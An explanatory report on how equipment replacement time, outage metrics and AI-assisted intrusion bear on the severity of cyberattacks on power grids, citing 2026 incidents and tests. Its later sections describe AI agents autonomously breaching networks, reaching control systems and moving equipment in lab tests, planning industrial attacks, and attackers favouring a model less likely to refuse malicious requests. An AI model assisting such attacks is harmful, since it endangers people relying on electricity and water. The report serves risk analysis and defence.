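# Equipment replacement time and the severity of AI-assisted attacks on power grids

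## The grid, its control systems and the question of severity

An electric power grid is the network of power stations, high-voltage lines, substations and local wires that brings electricity to users. Computers run much of that network, and a cyberattack on a grid is an attempt to interfere with the supply through those computers. Artificial intelligence has made breaking into computers quicker and cheaper, and analysts disagree about how much this increases the danger to grids. Some expect the harm to grow as break-ins get easier and attackers can reach more sites. Others think the harm depends mainly on whether attackers destroy equipment that takes years to replace. Judging between these views requires knowing how a grid works and how its operators restore it after a failure.

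### From power station to home

Large power stations are often far from their customers, so operators raise the voltage to reduce losses along the way. Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current along a wire. The power a line carries is the voltage multiplied by the current, while the power it loses as heat rises with the square of the current. Sending the same power at twenty times the voltage takes one twentieth of the current and loses one four-hundredth as much power in the same wire. Lehigh University's *Transporting Electricity* explains that grids use high voltage over long distances for this reason, sometimes for more than 400 miles.

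A generator step-up transformer beside the power station raises the voltage. Transmission lines then carry the power to a substation, where the voltage changes and operators switch lines in and out of service. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a substation can contain transformers and switching, protection and control equipment. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) describes how lower-voltage distribution lines run from there into the neighbourhood, often on shorter wooden poles along the road. A small local transformer makes the last reduction, to 120 volts in American homes.

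A transformer consists of coils of wire around a shared iron core. Alternating current in one coil creates a changing magnetic field in the core, which drives a current in the other coil. The voltages are proportional to the number of turns, so a coil with twenty times as many turns delivers about twenty times the voltage. Small transformers on poles and large ones at major substations work the same way, but losing one is very different from losing the other. Distribution transformers, the small kind, are a commodity. Congress defines them as those with an input of 34.5 kilovolts or less, and utilities add or replace between 1.4 million and 2.4 million of them a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers*.

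Large power transformers are custom-built and often weigh hundreds of tons. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, reported in *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017) that transformers for 345 kilovolts and above are expensive, slow to manufacture and hard to move. Manufacturers have often tailored their electrical properties to one location, so a utility cannot count on borrowing a unit from elsewhere. Lead times for large transformers, from order to delivery, ran from 80 to 210 weeks according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president.

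Losing one machine does not usually cause a blackout, because the grid is a mesh. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), in *U.S. electric system is made up of interconnections and balancing authorities* (2016), counted more than 7,300 power plants and nearly 160,000 miles of high-voltage line serving 145 million customers, with several routes along which power could flow if a line or a plant failed. The same connections can also spread failures. Organisations called balancing authorities must match supply and demand from moment to moment. A mismatch, or a failure that overloads another line, can cause a cascading blackout, in which each failure overloads or disconnects other parts of the grid.

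### Control systems and office computers

A mesh of that size has to be run remotely, through a control system. This is the set of computers and devices that monitor and operate physical equipment, which engineers also call operational technology. On a grid, sensors in the substations send measurements to a control centre, where software combines them into a view of the whole network. Operators or automatic programs then send back commands to open a switch or adjust a voltage. Some devices act without waiting for the control centre. Protective relays, for instance, measure current and voltage and disconnect a line or a machine when the readings go outside set limits.

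An electricity company also has ordinary office computers for email, billing and payroll. These differ from control systems in most ways that matter to security, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described in its 2023 guide to operational technology security. The first concern in an office is data, but in a control system it is human safety and then the physical process, because a wrong instruction can move physical equipment. Restarting an office computer is routine, while restarting a control system may interrupt the process it controls. Office computers last three to five years and are updated as new software is released. Control equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years. Its owners have to plan any outage for an update days or weeks ahead, and some of it runs on operating systems that their makers no longer support.

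Those differences both help and hinder attackers. Old, rarely updated equipment is easier to exploit once an attacker reaches it, but access to the office network does not by itself give control of the equipment. NIST advises operators to separate the corporate and control networks with a buffer zone, so that no traffic passes directly between them, and to give staff different log-ins for each. Where an operator has done this, a stolen email password does not by itself let an intruder into the control network.

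The other barrier is detailed knowledge of the particular grid. The National Academies concluded that a "breach alone is not sufficient to gain control of a system," and this applied to control systems as well as office systems. Intruders without that knowledge do not know in advance how to do damage with their access, and must spend time inside learning. They have often had that time. The National Academies cited a 2016 estimate by the security firm Mandiant that intruders in a typical information technology system went undetected for 140 days on average.

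In practice, control systems are separated from office networks to varying degrees. NIST notes that newer control systems use the same standard computers and network protocols as offices, and are far less isolated than the equipment they replaced. In March 2026, Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting US under secretary of energy, told McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, that hackers have probably already entered the IT networks of critical infrastructure and are waiting there to act when they choose. He also said that some small utilities have one person working on IT. His warning concerned access to IT networks, and the United States had not by then suffered a large-scale breach of its grid.

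### From break-in to recovery

An attack of this kind passes through four stages. *Getting in* means gaining access to any of the operator's computers. *Gaining control of equipment* means reaching the control system and being able to operate switches and machines through it. *Causing a physical effect* means stopping the flow of power or breaking equipment. *Recovery* runs from that moment until customers have power again. An attack can fail at any point before it causes a physical effect, and each stage calls for different defences, such as good passwords to keep intruders out and spare parts to speed up repairs.

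NIST's list of possible incidents includes false commands that shut equipment down and false commands that damage it, which are very different events for the operator. The National Academies note that relays and fuses give some protection against gross misoperation, so a command that would otherwise damage a machine may only disconnect it.

Recovery follows much the same order whatever the cause. Operators assess the damage, gather people and parts, decide what to repair first, and repair it. If a neighbouring part of the grid still has power, they restore power inwards from there. Otherwise they need a black start, in which a few generators that can start without outside power provide the power to start the others. After an attack on the control system, engineers must also find and remove the malicious software or rebuild the computers from trusted copies, and meanwhile crews may have to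 check switches by hand. The National Academies warned in 2017 that few utilities had staff with experience of doing this on a large scale, and that engineers borrowed from another company would struggle with an unfamiliar system.

Outages fall into two kinds, depending on what the operator has to do to end them. A reversible outage ends when people switch equipment back on or restore software, because nothing essential is broken. A replacement-limited outage lasts until somebody repairs, replaces or bypasses the damaged equipment. A lift in a block of flats shows the difference. If somebody presses the emergency stop, the lift stands still until the caretaker resets it. If the motor burns out, the residents have to climb the stairs until the manufacturer builds a new one and it arrives. The wait is the same whether the motor failed through sabotage, a software fault or old age.

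The two terms describe what ends an outage, but they do not determine how long it lasts. If someone kept pressing a lift's stop button, the residents could be using the stairs all week even though the motor worked. If the building had a second lift, a burnt-out motor in the first would barely affect them.

### What decides severity

The strong form of the claim tested here is that replacement time decides severity. Suppose two attacks black out the same region by disconnecting lines and corrupting software, but one also wrecks large transformers. Wrecking the transformers might extend the outage from days to many months. According to the strong claim, that gap outweighs every other difference between attacks, including how the attackers got in and how much skill they needed. If so, a tool that made break-ins ten times easier would add little to the worst possible harm unless it also helped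 attackers destroy equipment. A country with enough spare transformers, and the means to move them, would also have capped the damage.

People who write about grid security often argue from replacement time. *Interdependency*, an article on the homeland security news site HSToday, argues that utilities recover from major storms within days or weeks because storms mostly bring down lines and pole-mounted transformers, whereas a destroyed high-voltage transformer or turbine can take months or even years to replace. That passage concerns physical attacks, and whether a cyberattack can do the same damage is a separate question. *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), which the equipment maker Siemens Energy contributed to POWER Magazine, contrasts the 15 minutes in which AI can exploit a vulnerability with the months that utilities take to recover. But utilities may spend those months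 rebuilding computers as well as waiting for machines, so the contrast supports the strong form of the argument only if the machines cause the delay.

The weak form is that replacement time matters most in the worst cases. The severity of an ordinary outage of hours or days depends on how many people lose power, the weather and how fast crews make repairs. The supply of new equipment becomes the controlling factor only when an outage lasts for weeks or longer. Someone can accept this and still think that a two-day blackout in a hard frost is worse than a two-month outage in a small district. The National Academies' findings fit the weak form. The Academies judged that recovery from even a large cascading blackout may be fairly quick if the grid's components have suffered no significant damage, but they added that restoration is considerably easier when the control systems still work. Physical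 damage is therefore only one of the things that slow restoration.

The rival view is that the ease and scale of intrusion determine how severe attacks are. Knake wrote in *Cyberattack on the US power grid*, a Council on Foreign Relations memorandum that predates today's AI models, that disrupting grid operations would be "extremely difficult but not impossible" and would take months of planning, significant resources and a team with a broad range of expertise. If the scarcity of such skill has kept attacks rare and small, then anything that relieves it should make them more frequent and larger. Security specialists told Sabin (2026), for *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, that AI is cutting the time and expertise needed to understand specialised equipment and exploit existing weaknesses. Sabin (2026) also reported, in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water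 systems*, that by October 2026 some models could plan attacks on industrial systems with high success rates in tests.

In the summer of 2026, hackers with Iranian backing broke into a British power plant and caused a four-day shutdown, according to a Telegraph report that Sabin cites, but the country's wider supply was unaffected. Supporters of the rival view can cite the break-in, while supporters of the claim can cite its lack of effect on the wider supply.

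Some of the disagreement comes from confusing how often attacks succeed with how severe a successful attack is. Easier intrusion plainly affects how often they succeed, but a person could consistently expect many more attacks and no change in the worst of them. The rival view contradicts the strong form only if it includes the claim that ease and scale make individual attacks worse. That could happen if simultaneous intrusions cut off more people and stretched the same repair crews, or if attackers could interrupt the recovery.

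The strong form of the argument, that replacement time decides how severe an attack is, is hardest to defend if attackers could keep a grid down without breaking anything. Such an outage could be both catastrophic and reversible. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, considers two ways an attack might cause $100 billion of damage: by breaking critical equipment, or by triggering a cascading blackout and then sustaining it. GovAI found no single technical obstacle on either path. It concluded that the main limit is the ability to coordinate many different skills in one operation, so how far AI supplies that ability matters to both sides of the debate.

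## Measuring a blackout by people and hours

Deciding which attacks would be worst means comparing blackouts of very different shapes, such as a city without power for an evening and a valley without it for a month. The severity of an attack is the harm it does if it succeeds. The simplest measure of that harm is the number of affected customers added up over time. A customer is an account with the utility, usually a household or a business, and one customer without power for one hour makes one customer-hour. For a whole blackout the sum is:

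customer-hours = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ

Here c is the number of customers who lose power in each failure, and d is the number of hours they go without it. Pandey, Kandaperumal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Resiliency metrics quantifying emergency response in a distribution system* that the total is also the area under a curve of customers still without power, plotted against time. A small number of customers without power for weeks can add more to the total than a large number without power for an evening.

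Data on nine storms since 2022 show that the number of customers who lose power can be a misleading measure of a blackout. One storm cut off 128,132 customers and caused 282,653 customer-hours of outage. Another cut off fewer customers, 111,156, but caused 576,270 customer-hours because the average customer was without power for about five hours instead of two.

### A million customers, two kinds of wait

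Suppose an attack cuts power to a million customers. Operators reconnect 900,000 of them within 8 hours by switching undamaged equipment back on. The other 100,000 depend on equipment that the attack destroyed, and wait 20 days for replacements to arrive.

| Customers | Wait | Customer-hours | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 reconnected by switching | 8 hours | 7.2 million | 13% |
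| 100,000 waiting for equipment | 20 days | 48 million | 87% |

A tenth of the customers account for 87% of the harm, measured in customer-hours, because each of them waits 60 times as long for power as the others.

Now suppose that crews find a temporary way to supply those 100,000 customers after 2 days, perhaps with a mobile transformer. Their loss drops to 4.8 million customer-hours, which is 40% of a new total of 12 million. Severity falls by 78% even though the replacement equipment arrives no sooner, because the customers no longer need it to get power.

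If the 100,000 wait three days, they lose 7.2 million customer-hours, the same as everyone else together, and if they wait longer they account for most of the total. The size of the group matters as much as the wait. If only 1,000 customers had waited the 20 days, they would have lost 480,000 customer-hours, about 6% of the total. A machine's replacement time therefore affects severity only through the customers who can't get power without it. This weakens the strong form of the claim, since two machines with the same lead time can differ greatly in how many people depend on them.

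Real blackouts also leave some customers without power for much longer than most. According to Economic Insight's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long-duration supply interruptions* (2025), a consultancy study for a British network operator, Storm Arwen cut off more than a million customers in November 2021. About 40,000 of them waited more than three days for power to return, and nearly 4,000 waited more than a week. Those 40,000 lost at least 2.9 million customer-hours, the same total as 360,000 customers losing power for 8 hours.

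Utilities create some of this tail by choosing which repairs to make first. According to the National Academies, utilities give priority to critical users such as hospitals and to the repairs that reconnect the most customers. That order keeps total customer-hours down, but it leaves small groups with slow repairs until last.

### The indices that utilities report

Utilities use the same arithmetic to report their reliability every year. Collins (2026), in *Resilience Metrics*, a presentation from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, sets out the standard indices:

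- SAIDI, the System Average Interruption Duration Index, is the total time customers spent without power in a year, divided by all the customers the utility serves.
- SAIFI, the System Average Interruption Frequency Index, is the number of interruptions the average customer had.
- CAIDI, the Customer Average Interruption Duration Index, is the average time the utility took to restore power to a customer who lost it.
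- CELID, which stands for Customers Experiencing Long Interruption Durations, is the share of customers whose interruption lasted at least some set time.

Momentary interruptions, of five minutes or less, go into a separate index. Some utilities also report how many hours they took to restore power to a given percentage of affected customers, often 90%.

If the utility in the invented example serves two million customers and has no other outages that year, the indices are as follows.

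| Measure | 20-day wait | Temporary supply after 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| SAIDI | 27.6 hours | 6 hours |
| SAIFI | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CAIDI | 55.2 hours | 12 hours |
| Time to restore 90% of affected customers | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| CELID, three days or longer | 5% | 0% |
| SAIDI without major event days | 0 | 0 |

SAIFI and the 90% restoration time are the same in both cases, although one case is more than four times as severe as the other. CAIDI does differ, but no customer waited the 55 hours it gives, since nine in ten affected customers waited 8 hours and the rest waited 480. Only CELID shows that a minority had a very long wait, and only if the utility has set the threshold high enough.

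The zeros in the last row come from a rule about exceptional days. Collins explains that a day counts as a "major event day" when the logarithm of its SAIDI is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean logarithm of daily SAIDI over the previous five years. This should happen on about 2.3 days a year. IEEE (2004), the engineering association whose standard defines the indices, tells utilities to count an interruption that spans several days on the day it begins, and then to remove the major event days. Utilities would therefore count all 20 days of the invented blackout towards the day of the attack, and remove them along with that day.

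The rule is sensible because a hurricane would otherwise hide any change in how well a utility handles routine faults. But routine faults can account for a small share of the time customers spend without power. EIA's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025) found that the average American customer lost power for 11 hours in 2024, and that major events caused 80% of that time. Judging a grid's exposure to attack by its reliability score leaves out that 80%.

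### Turning lost electricity into money

Customer-hours count a flat and a factory equally. Economists account for the difference by estimating the value of lost load, which is the cost to customers of each unit of electricity they wanted but did not get. They multiply this value by the unsupplied energy to estimate the cost of a blackout.

Most estimates of outage costs come from surveys. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024), commissioned by the Texas grid operator, asked 2,991 households whether they would pay to avoid various outages and 1,711 businesses what the outages would cost them. Averaged over all customers, a one-hour outage cost $35,685 per megawatt-hour not supplied. An average British household uses a megawatt-hour in four to five months. The figure was $3,964 for households alone and $666,907 for small businesses, which lose a lot of money relative to the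 little electricity they use.

The average cost per megawatt-hour also changed with the length of the outage, falling to $10,435 for 8 hours and rising again to $13,581 for 16. On these figures, sixteen one-hour blackouts would cost about 2.6 times as much as one sixteen-hour blackout with the same customer-hours. A series of short, reversible outages may therefore do more harm than its customer-hours suggest, which favours the view that easier intrusion matters.

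If an analyst uses one fixed value instead, the result is just customer-hours multiplied by a constant. Economic Insight uses £22,600 per megawatt-hour for Britain, or £167 a day for an average household. If every customer were such a household, the invented attack would cost £384 million at that rate, and those waiting for equipment would still bear 87% of it.

A fixed value is also based on surveys about short outages. Economic Insight notes that the British figure comes from questions about interruptions of up to four hours. According to Larsen (2025), the surveys behind Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's cost calculator stop at 24 hours, and the laboratory does not use the answers to its one question about a three-day outage when it updates the calculator. Brattle estimated values for one and three days but considered them too uncertain to use directly in planning for long outages.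 Few people have been through a long outage, so most have little experience to base their answers on.

Economic Insight tried to fill the gap by adding costs that appear or grow with time, such as spoiled food, lost work and the price of staying somewhere warm. In its worked example, a vulnerable household with an electric car loses power for five days. The estimated cost is £835 using the value of lost load alone and £2,304 using the fuller method.

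### Deaths, critical users and the later days

No index includes deaths. Money estimates can, but they usually give them little weight or leave them out. In Economic Insight's example, the risk to a vulnerable person's health from five days without heating adds £25, while spoiled food adds £86. Surveys of what people would pay have a further bias. Brattle's review of earlier studies found that poorer households may report lower values because they are less able to pay, so a planner who relies on those values would treat the same cold night as a smaller loss in a poorer home.

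Customer-hours similarly understate the importance of critical users. A hospital, fire station or waterworks counts as one customer or a handful, but thousands of people can depend on it. An outage can therefore be much more or much less harmful than its total suggests, depending on whether it hits these sites. The measure also misses people who still have power but whose supermarket or employer does not.

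Customer-hours also weight the twentieth day of an outage the same as the first. Later days may well be worse, as generator fuel, medicines and savings run out. *Estimates of the Economic Impacts of Long-Duration, Widespread Power Disruptions* (Baik, LaCommare and colleagues, 2025) puts the direct cost to customers of an outage across Puerto Rico at $1 billion for one day, $5 billion for 14 days and $29 billion for 30, so the last 16 days of a 30-day outage would cost nearly five times as much as the first 14.

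That steep rise may not be due to duration alone. The survey's one-day scenario covered a neighbourhood, the 14-day scenario a region and the 30-day scenario the whole territory, so the answers mix the effects of duration and area. The researchers also fitted curves that steepen by construction, a quadratic for households and an exponential for businesses. But their totals leave out deaths, illness and knock-on losses to other firms, which could well make a long outage worse.

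Sue Wing, Larsen and colleagues, in *A Method to estimate the economy-wide consequences*, found no such acceleration in the territory of the largest utility in Illinois. They estimated losses in economic output of $1.8 billion for a one-day blackout, $3.7 billion for three days and $15.2 billion for 14, so the cost per day fell from $1.8 billion to about $1.1 billion. The cost per day in Puerto Rico also fell over the first fortnight and rose only afterwards, in a period the Illinois estimates do not cover. The 87% in the invented example may understate the share of the harm that falls on customers who wait 20 days if losses accelerate after two weeks, but it overstates that share if the cost per day keeps falling.

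### Severity and risk

In its simplest form, the yearly risk from one kind of attack is the chance that it succeeds in a given year multiplied by its severity, measured in customer-hours without power.

Suppose the invented attack has a 1% chance of succeeding each year. With a 20-day wait, the risk is 1% of 55.2 million, or 552,000 customer-hours a year. If the utility prepares a temporary supply that cuts the wait to 2 days, the risk drops to 120,000. If AI then makes a successful attack five times as likely, the risk rises to 600,000 customer-hours a year, which is higher than it was at the start even though each successful attack is 78% less severe. Analysts could correctly report both that the worst case had improved and that the grid was in more danger.

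For storms, engineers can estimate both parts from records. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, plotted how often events at five American utilities exceeded a given size, measured in customer-minutes per customer served. Among large events, the frequency fell roughly as a power of the size. At a utility in Iowa the exponent was 0.74, so events at least ten times as large were only about 5.5 times rarer. Three of the five utilities had exponents below 1. With an exponent that low, rare, huge events contribute more to the expected total than common, smaller ones, and past averages are a poor guide to the future because one new event can change them greatly. A utility mainly serving the Boston area had an exponent of 1.44, so events at least ten times as large were about 28 times rarer and contributed less to the total.

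This is some support for concentrating on worst cases, but the records come from ordinary outages and bad weather. Attackers choose their targets and change their methods, and too few attacks on grids have succeeded to draw a comparable curve. Estimates of likelihood therefore depend on judgements about who wants to attack and how capable they are. Severity is easier to estimate, because engineers can find out how many customers depend on a machine and how long it takes to replace.

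Severity and likelihood are not fully independent, either. If overlapping attacks stretch the same repair crews, d in the formula grows for everyone waiting.

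## How AI changes the work of breaking into grid operators

The risk from cyberattacks depends on how often they succeed and how much harm each one does. AI could raise either, but most of the evidence so far is about how often attacks succeed. As of late 2026, attackers use AI models to find software flaws, survey a victim's network, plan the steps of an attack and work around the clock. Security teams use similar models to find the flaws before attackers do.

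How much AI helps attackers depends on which stage of the attack it improves. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of getting into a utility's computers, then a 20% chance of gaining control of equipment, and then a 10% chance of causing a serious physical effect. With these invented figures, the whole attack has a 1% chance of succeeding. Even a tool that made getting in certain would raise that to only 2%, while one that raised the last figure from 10% to 50% would raise it to 5%. The group could also use AI to try more often. Ten independent attempts at 1% each would give it nearly a 10% chance of succeeding at least once.

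### Getting in

AI helps attackers most at this stage, and the evidence comes from real break-ins as well as tests. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that their team at the security company Palo Alto Networks investigated. The attacker used AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, and breached a company's network within hours. The company was not a grid operator, but electricity companies' office networks run on much the same kinds of computers.

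Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a leading model can now carry out a whole intrusion into a real network by itself. Booz Allen is a US contractor that sells cyber defence, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which has no such interest, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 for *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. It used two practice networks, one imitating a company and the other an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model used brought roughly the same amount of extra progress. The researchers saw no sign of this levelling off, which means that an attacker with more money can get further with the same model.

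AI also lets the same people attack more often. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, cites a Bloomberg report from August 2026 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers can launch more than twice as many attacks with AI as before. Taiwanese researchers found that the hackers mostly use DeepSeek, a Chinese model that is less capable than its rivals but cheap to run and less likely to refuse malicious requests. If so, restricting access to the most capable models would not stop the growth in attacks.

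AI can make smaller targets worth attacking. The Center for AI Safety cites an analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, of why US wastewater systems have become more attractive targets. Each facility serves a small area, so disrupting one was rarely worth a hacker's effort, but AI can automate much of the work and let hackers attack many facilities in parallel. The same reasoning applies to small electricity companies, some of which have one person working on IT.

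Many small blackouts can still add up to less lost service than a single large one. If simultaneous attacks on small utilities cut off 500,000 customers for 6 hours, the loss would be 3 million customer-hours. That is about a twentieth of the 55.2 million lost in the earlier hypothetical attack, in which 100,000 customers waited 20 days for equipment.

Attackers were already getting in without much help from AI. Jones (2026), in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*, describes court records of a years-long campaign whose targets included power companies and the US Department of Energy. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that hackers whom US agencies believe are linked to Iran have attacked industrial controllers in government facilities, water systems and the energy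 sector since at least March 2026. They did not need to exploit a software flaw, because the controllers were reachable from the internet. AI can save attackers time when equipment is this exposed, but it has few barriers left to remove.

### Gaining control of equipment

Obscurity used to give control systems some protection. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, reports security experts' view that the expertise and effort needed to attack these systems often discouraged hackers, and that AI is dramatically lowering this barrier. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its technical manuals before they could target it. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory led by the US National Security Agency, warns that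 AI dramatically reduces the time and expertise needed to develop working tools for attacking industrial controllers.

Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that Booz Allen tested AI models in eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory and that they met their objectives in all eight. Starting from the edge of a network, the models reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They moved physical equipment within minutes, although the systems were unfamiliar, and adapted when something blocked them. In 2017 the National Academies had assumed that intruders would need time inside a network to learn how to do damage. If Booz Allen's result holds at working utilities, defenders will have much less time to notice an intruder. But a laboratory test does not measure how soon a utility's staff would react, or how often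 protective relays would stop a dangerous command.

*Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a second experiment, which went less smoothly. Researchers at the security company Forescout used Anthropic's Claude to adapt an existing attack on one industrial controller to a different model. The work cost hundreds of dollars, a trivial amount for a state, but it ended by disabling the device. This would have stopped an attacker from operating equipment through the controller, though it might have been enough for one who only wanted to cause disruption.

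There is less evidence from real attacks. According to TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks*, the industrial security company Dragos confirmed that AI models had autonomously targeted the control system of a water utility in Mexico. The intruder using the models attacked nine Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. The case shows that attackers have started to use AI to target control systems outside the laboratory, but it is weaker evidence that AI can operate the equipment once it has access.

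### The Frenos planning tests

Frenos, which sells security products, tested whether AI can plan an attack on an industrial system. Sabin reported the results in October 2026. The researchers ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts to build a complete attack plan. They gave each model information about potential targets and asked it to work out the steps to a set objective.

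Three of the ten models succeeded in about 90% of attempts, but the others did far worse. The three that the researchers considered frontier models succeeded between 17.9% and 31.9% of the time. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the strongest foreign one succeeded 36.2% of the time and the strongest American one 5.2%. A group's chances therefore depend heavily on which model it can use. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three best are available to the public.

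The tests measured how well models planned from information they were given, and no model had to act on real equipment. Attackers would first have to gather the information themselves, and some of it might be wrong or out of date. A plan that looks complete can also fail because a relay disconnects the machine or an engineer notices something odd. A model with a 90% success rate at planning could therefore still have a very low success rate in attacks. Frenos also benefits commercially if utilities worry about AI, although that does not make its figures wrong.

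The results may understate what AI can do. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that the researchers had used a relatively simple setup and that software giving the models more context and feedback could have improved their performance. Planning also matters more than its place in the sequence suggests, because a shortage of people who can combine many skills has been one of the main limits on large attacks.

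### Causing a physical effect

Real attacks are the best test of whether AI has made physical harm more likely, and US utilities faced many in 2026. EPA (2026) and three other agencies warned in April that Iran-affiliated hackers were attacking control equipment at water utilities and had disrupted some of it. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the warning also covered the energy sector, and that some victims had suffered disrupted operations and financial losses.

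A larger wave of attacks began in July. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) describes attacks on the small industrial computers that monitor and run equipment such as pumps. Water companies in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. Operators lost the ability to monitor or control some of their equipment, and the effects included flooding and lost water pressure. CISA (2026), the US agency that defends infrastructure against cyberattacks, said the attacks had led to boil-water notices and sustained periods of manual operation.

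CISA later said hackers had targeted more than 100 exposed water systems in at least 12 states in July without causing significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. The hackers may not have succeeded against all of these systems.

More than 30 of the targeted water systems were in Minnesota. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* reports that one city's treatment plant was offline for nearly two hours before staff restored it. Other cities kept water flowing with manual procedures, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) describes how a water tower supplied a town while its plant was down. These outages were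 reversible and ended without anyone waiting for a large replacement machine.

Water systems are an imperfect guide to electricity. A water tower can supply a town for hours after the plant stops, but grid operators have to match supply and demand constantly, so the same interruption could reach electricity customers sooner. However, the grid is meshed, so power can often take another route when one site fails, an alternative that a town with a single water plant lacks.

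Two incidents in 2026 involved electricity companies, and neither is known to have caused a blackout. In one, a British power plant shut down for four days, which did not affect the country's wider supply. Mueller told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind this shutdown and the US water attacks. The public does not know what type of plant it was or which devices the hackers reached. In the other, an intrusion disrupted billing and telephones at a Colorado electric cooperative, according to DysruptionHub's *Network intrusion disrupts Sangre de Cristo Electric Association services in Colorado* (2026). A ransomware group said it had stolen data there and threatened further disruption.

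The published evidence that AI played a part in these attacks is limited. The best-documented claim is from NSA (2026), which announced in August that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States, in sectors including energy generation and distribution. NSA described this activity as reconnaissance and capability development, which are preparations for an attack. The July attacks that FBI and EPA described were on another manufacturer's controllers, and neither their notice nor CISA's of the same day mentions AI. AI may have helped with the July attacks, but the published evidence does not show that it did.

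The evidence about who is responsible is also indirect. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) reports that US intelligence agencies think Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) summarises research by the security company Recorded Future on the Iranian group CyberAv3ngers. OpenAI banned accounts linked to the group in 2024, and the group has since moved from personal chatbot accounts to running AI tools on its own infrastructure. *U.S. energy utilities in crosshairs of Iran-linked hackers* (Geller, 2026) reported in December that the group had begun a campaign against the energy sector, and that Palo Alto Networks considered it increasingly bold and destructive.

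Digital attacks can damage equipment. In October 2026 hackers interfered with refrigeration controllers at more than 700 shops in France, which caused fires, damaged equipment and led to the loss of food worth tens of millions of euros. France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Recorded Future thinks the group CyberAv3ngers probably belongs to that unit, but the company has not independently tied the group's infrastructure to the French attack. SecurityBrief reports that in 2025 hackers also tried to affect equipment at Polish heat and power plants and renewable energy sites. There is no public evidence that AI helped to cause damage in any of these cases.

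Help Net Security explains that attackers often lack the knowledge to turn access into damage. An intruder who can switch a machine off may not know what would harm it, or how to get past the devices that protect it. The security company Kaspersky expects this limit to weaken. It argues that industrial firms are putting their engineering problems into public AI models, and that attackers will eventually use the knowledge that accumulates there. This is a forecast, but the laboratory results give it some support, because a model that can find its way around unfamiliar equipment already has some of the knowledge that attackers lacked.

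### Recovery

There is no good public evidence that attackers have used AI to make an outage last longer. In the cases above, recovery depended on ordinary factors, such as whether staff could work by hand and had clean copies of their software. The FBI and EPA list the ability to switch to manual operation among the factors that determined how badly the attacks affected each water utility.

Many operators cannot run manually for long. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) summarises an industry coalition's report, which cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Only 15% of respondents said their organisation could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The survey was not limited to electricity companies, but it suggests that an attack on software alone could become serious after two days, even if no machinery were broken.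 The strong claim that replacement time decides severity is hard to reconcile with such an outage.

AI could help attackers prolong an outage. Thomas told Sabin that, once attackers are inside an industrial network, "AI doesn't have the problem with patience," describing how it might quietly map systems and find weaknesses without the time limits human hackers face. Such a tool might also regain access while engineers, who need rest, were rebuilding the control system. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this against a utility. A demonstration would be better evidence that intrusion determines severity than faster break-ins would be.

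### What AI does for grid defenders

Defenders can use AI to search their own systems for weaknesses. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy uses AI to find vulnerabilities in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another. These models can also help with recovery. An operator who knows that a pumping station and a telephone exchange rely on the same substation can plan to restore that substation first. The experts Alspach interviewed also expect AI to help protect industrial systems that have always been hard to secure.

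The Center for AI Safety nevertheless judges that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers can search thousands of systems for the same weakness and need only one unpatched system, while defenders have to fix their devices one at a time. The imbalance is worse for control systems because even when AI finds a flaw in an afternoon, the fix often has to wait for a planned outage.

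This suggests that defenders gain most from AI when it leads to changes that need no software update, such as taking a controller off the public internet. Operators often lack the money and staff to make these changes, and several programmes now try to supply them. One is Project Watershed 250, a six-month US government pilot that looks for weaknesses at facilities in Texas and may expand nationwide. Sabin's October report lists others run by AI companies and security organisations.

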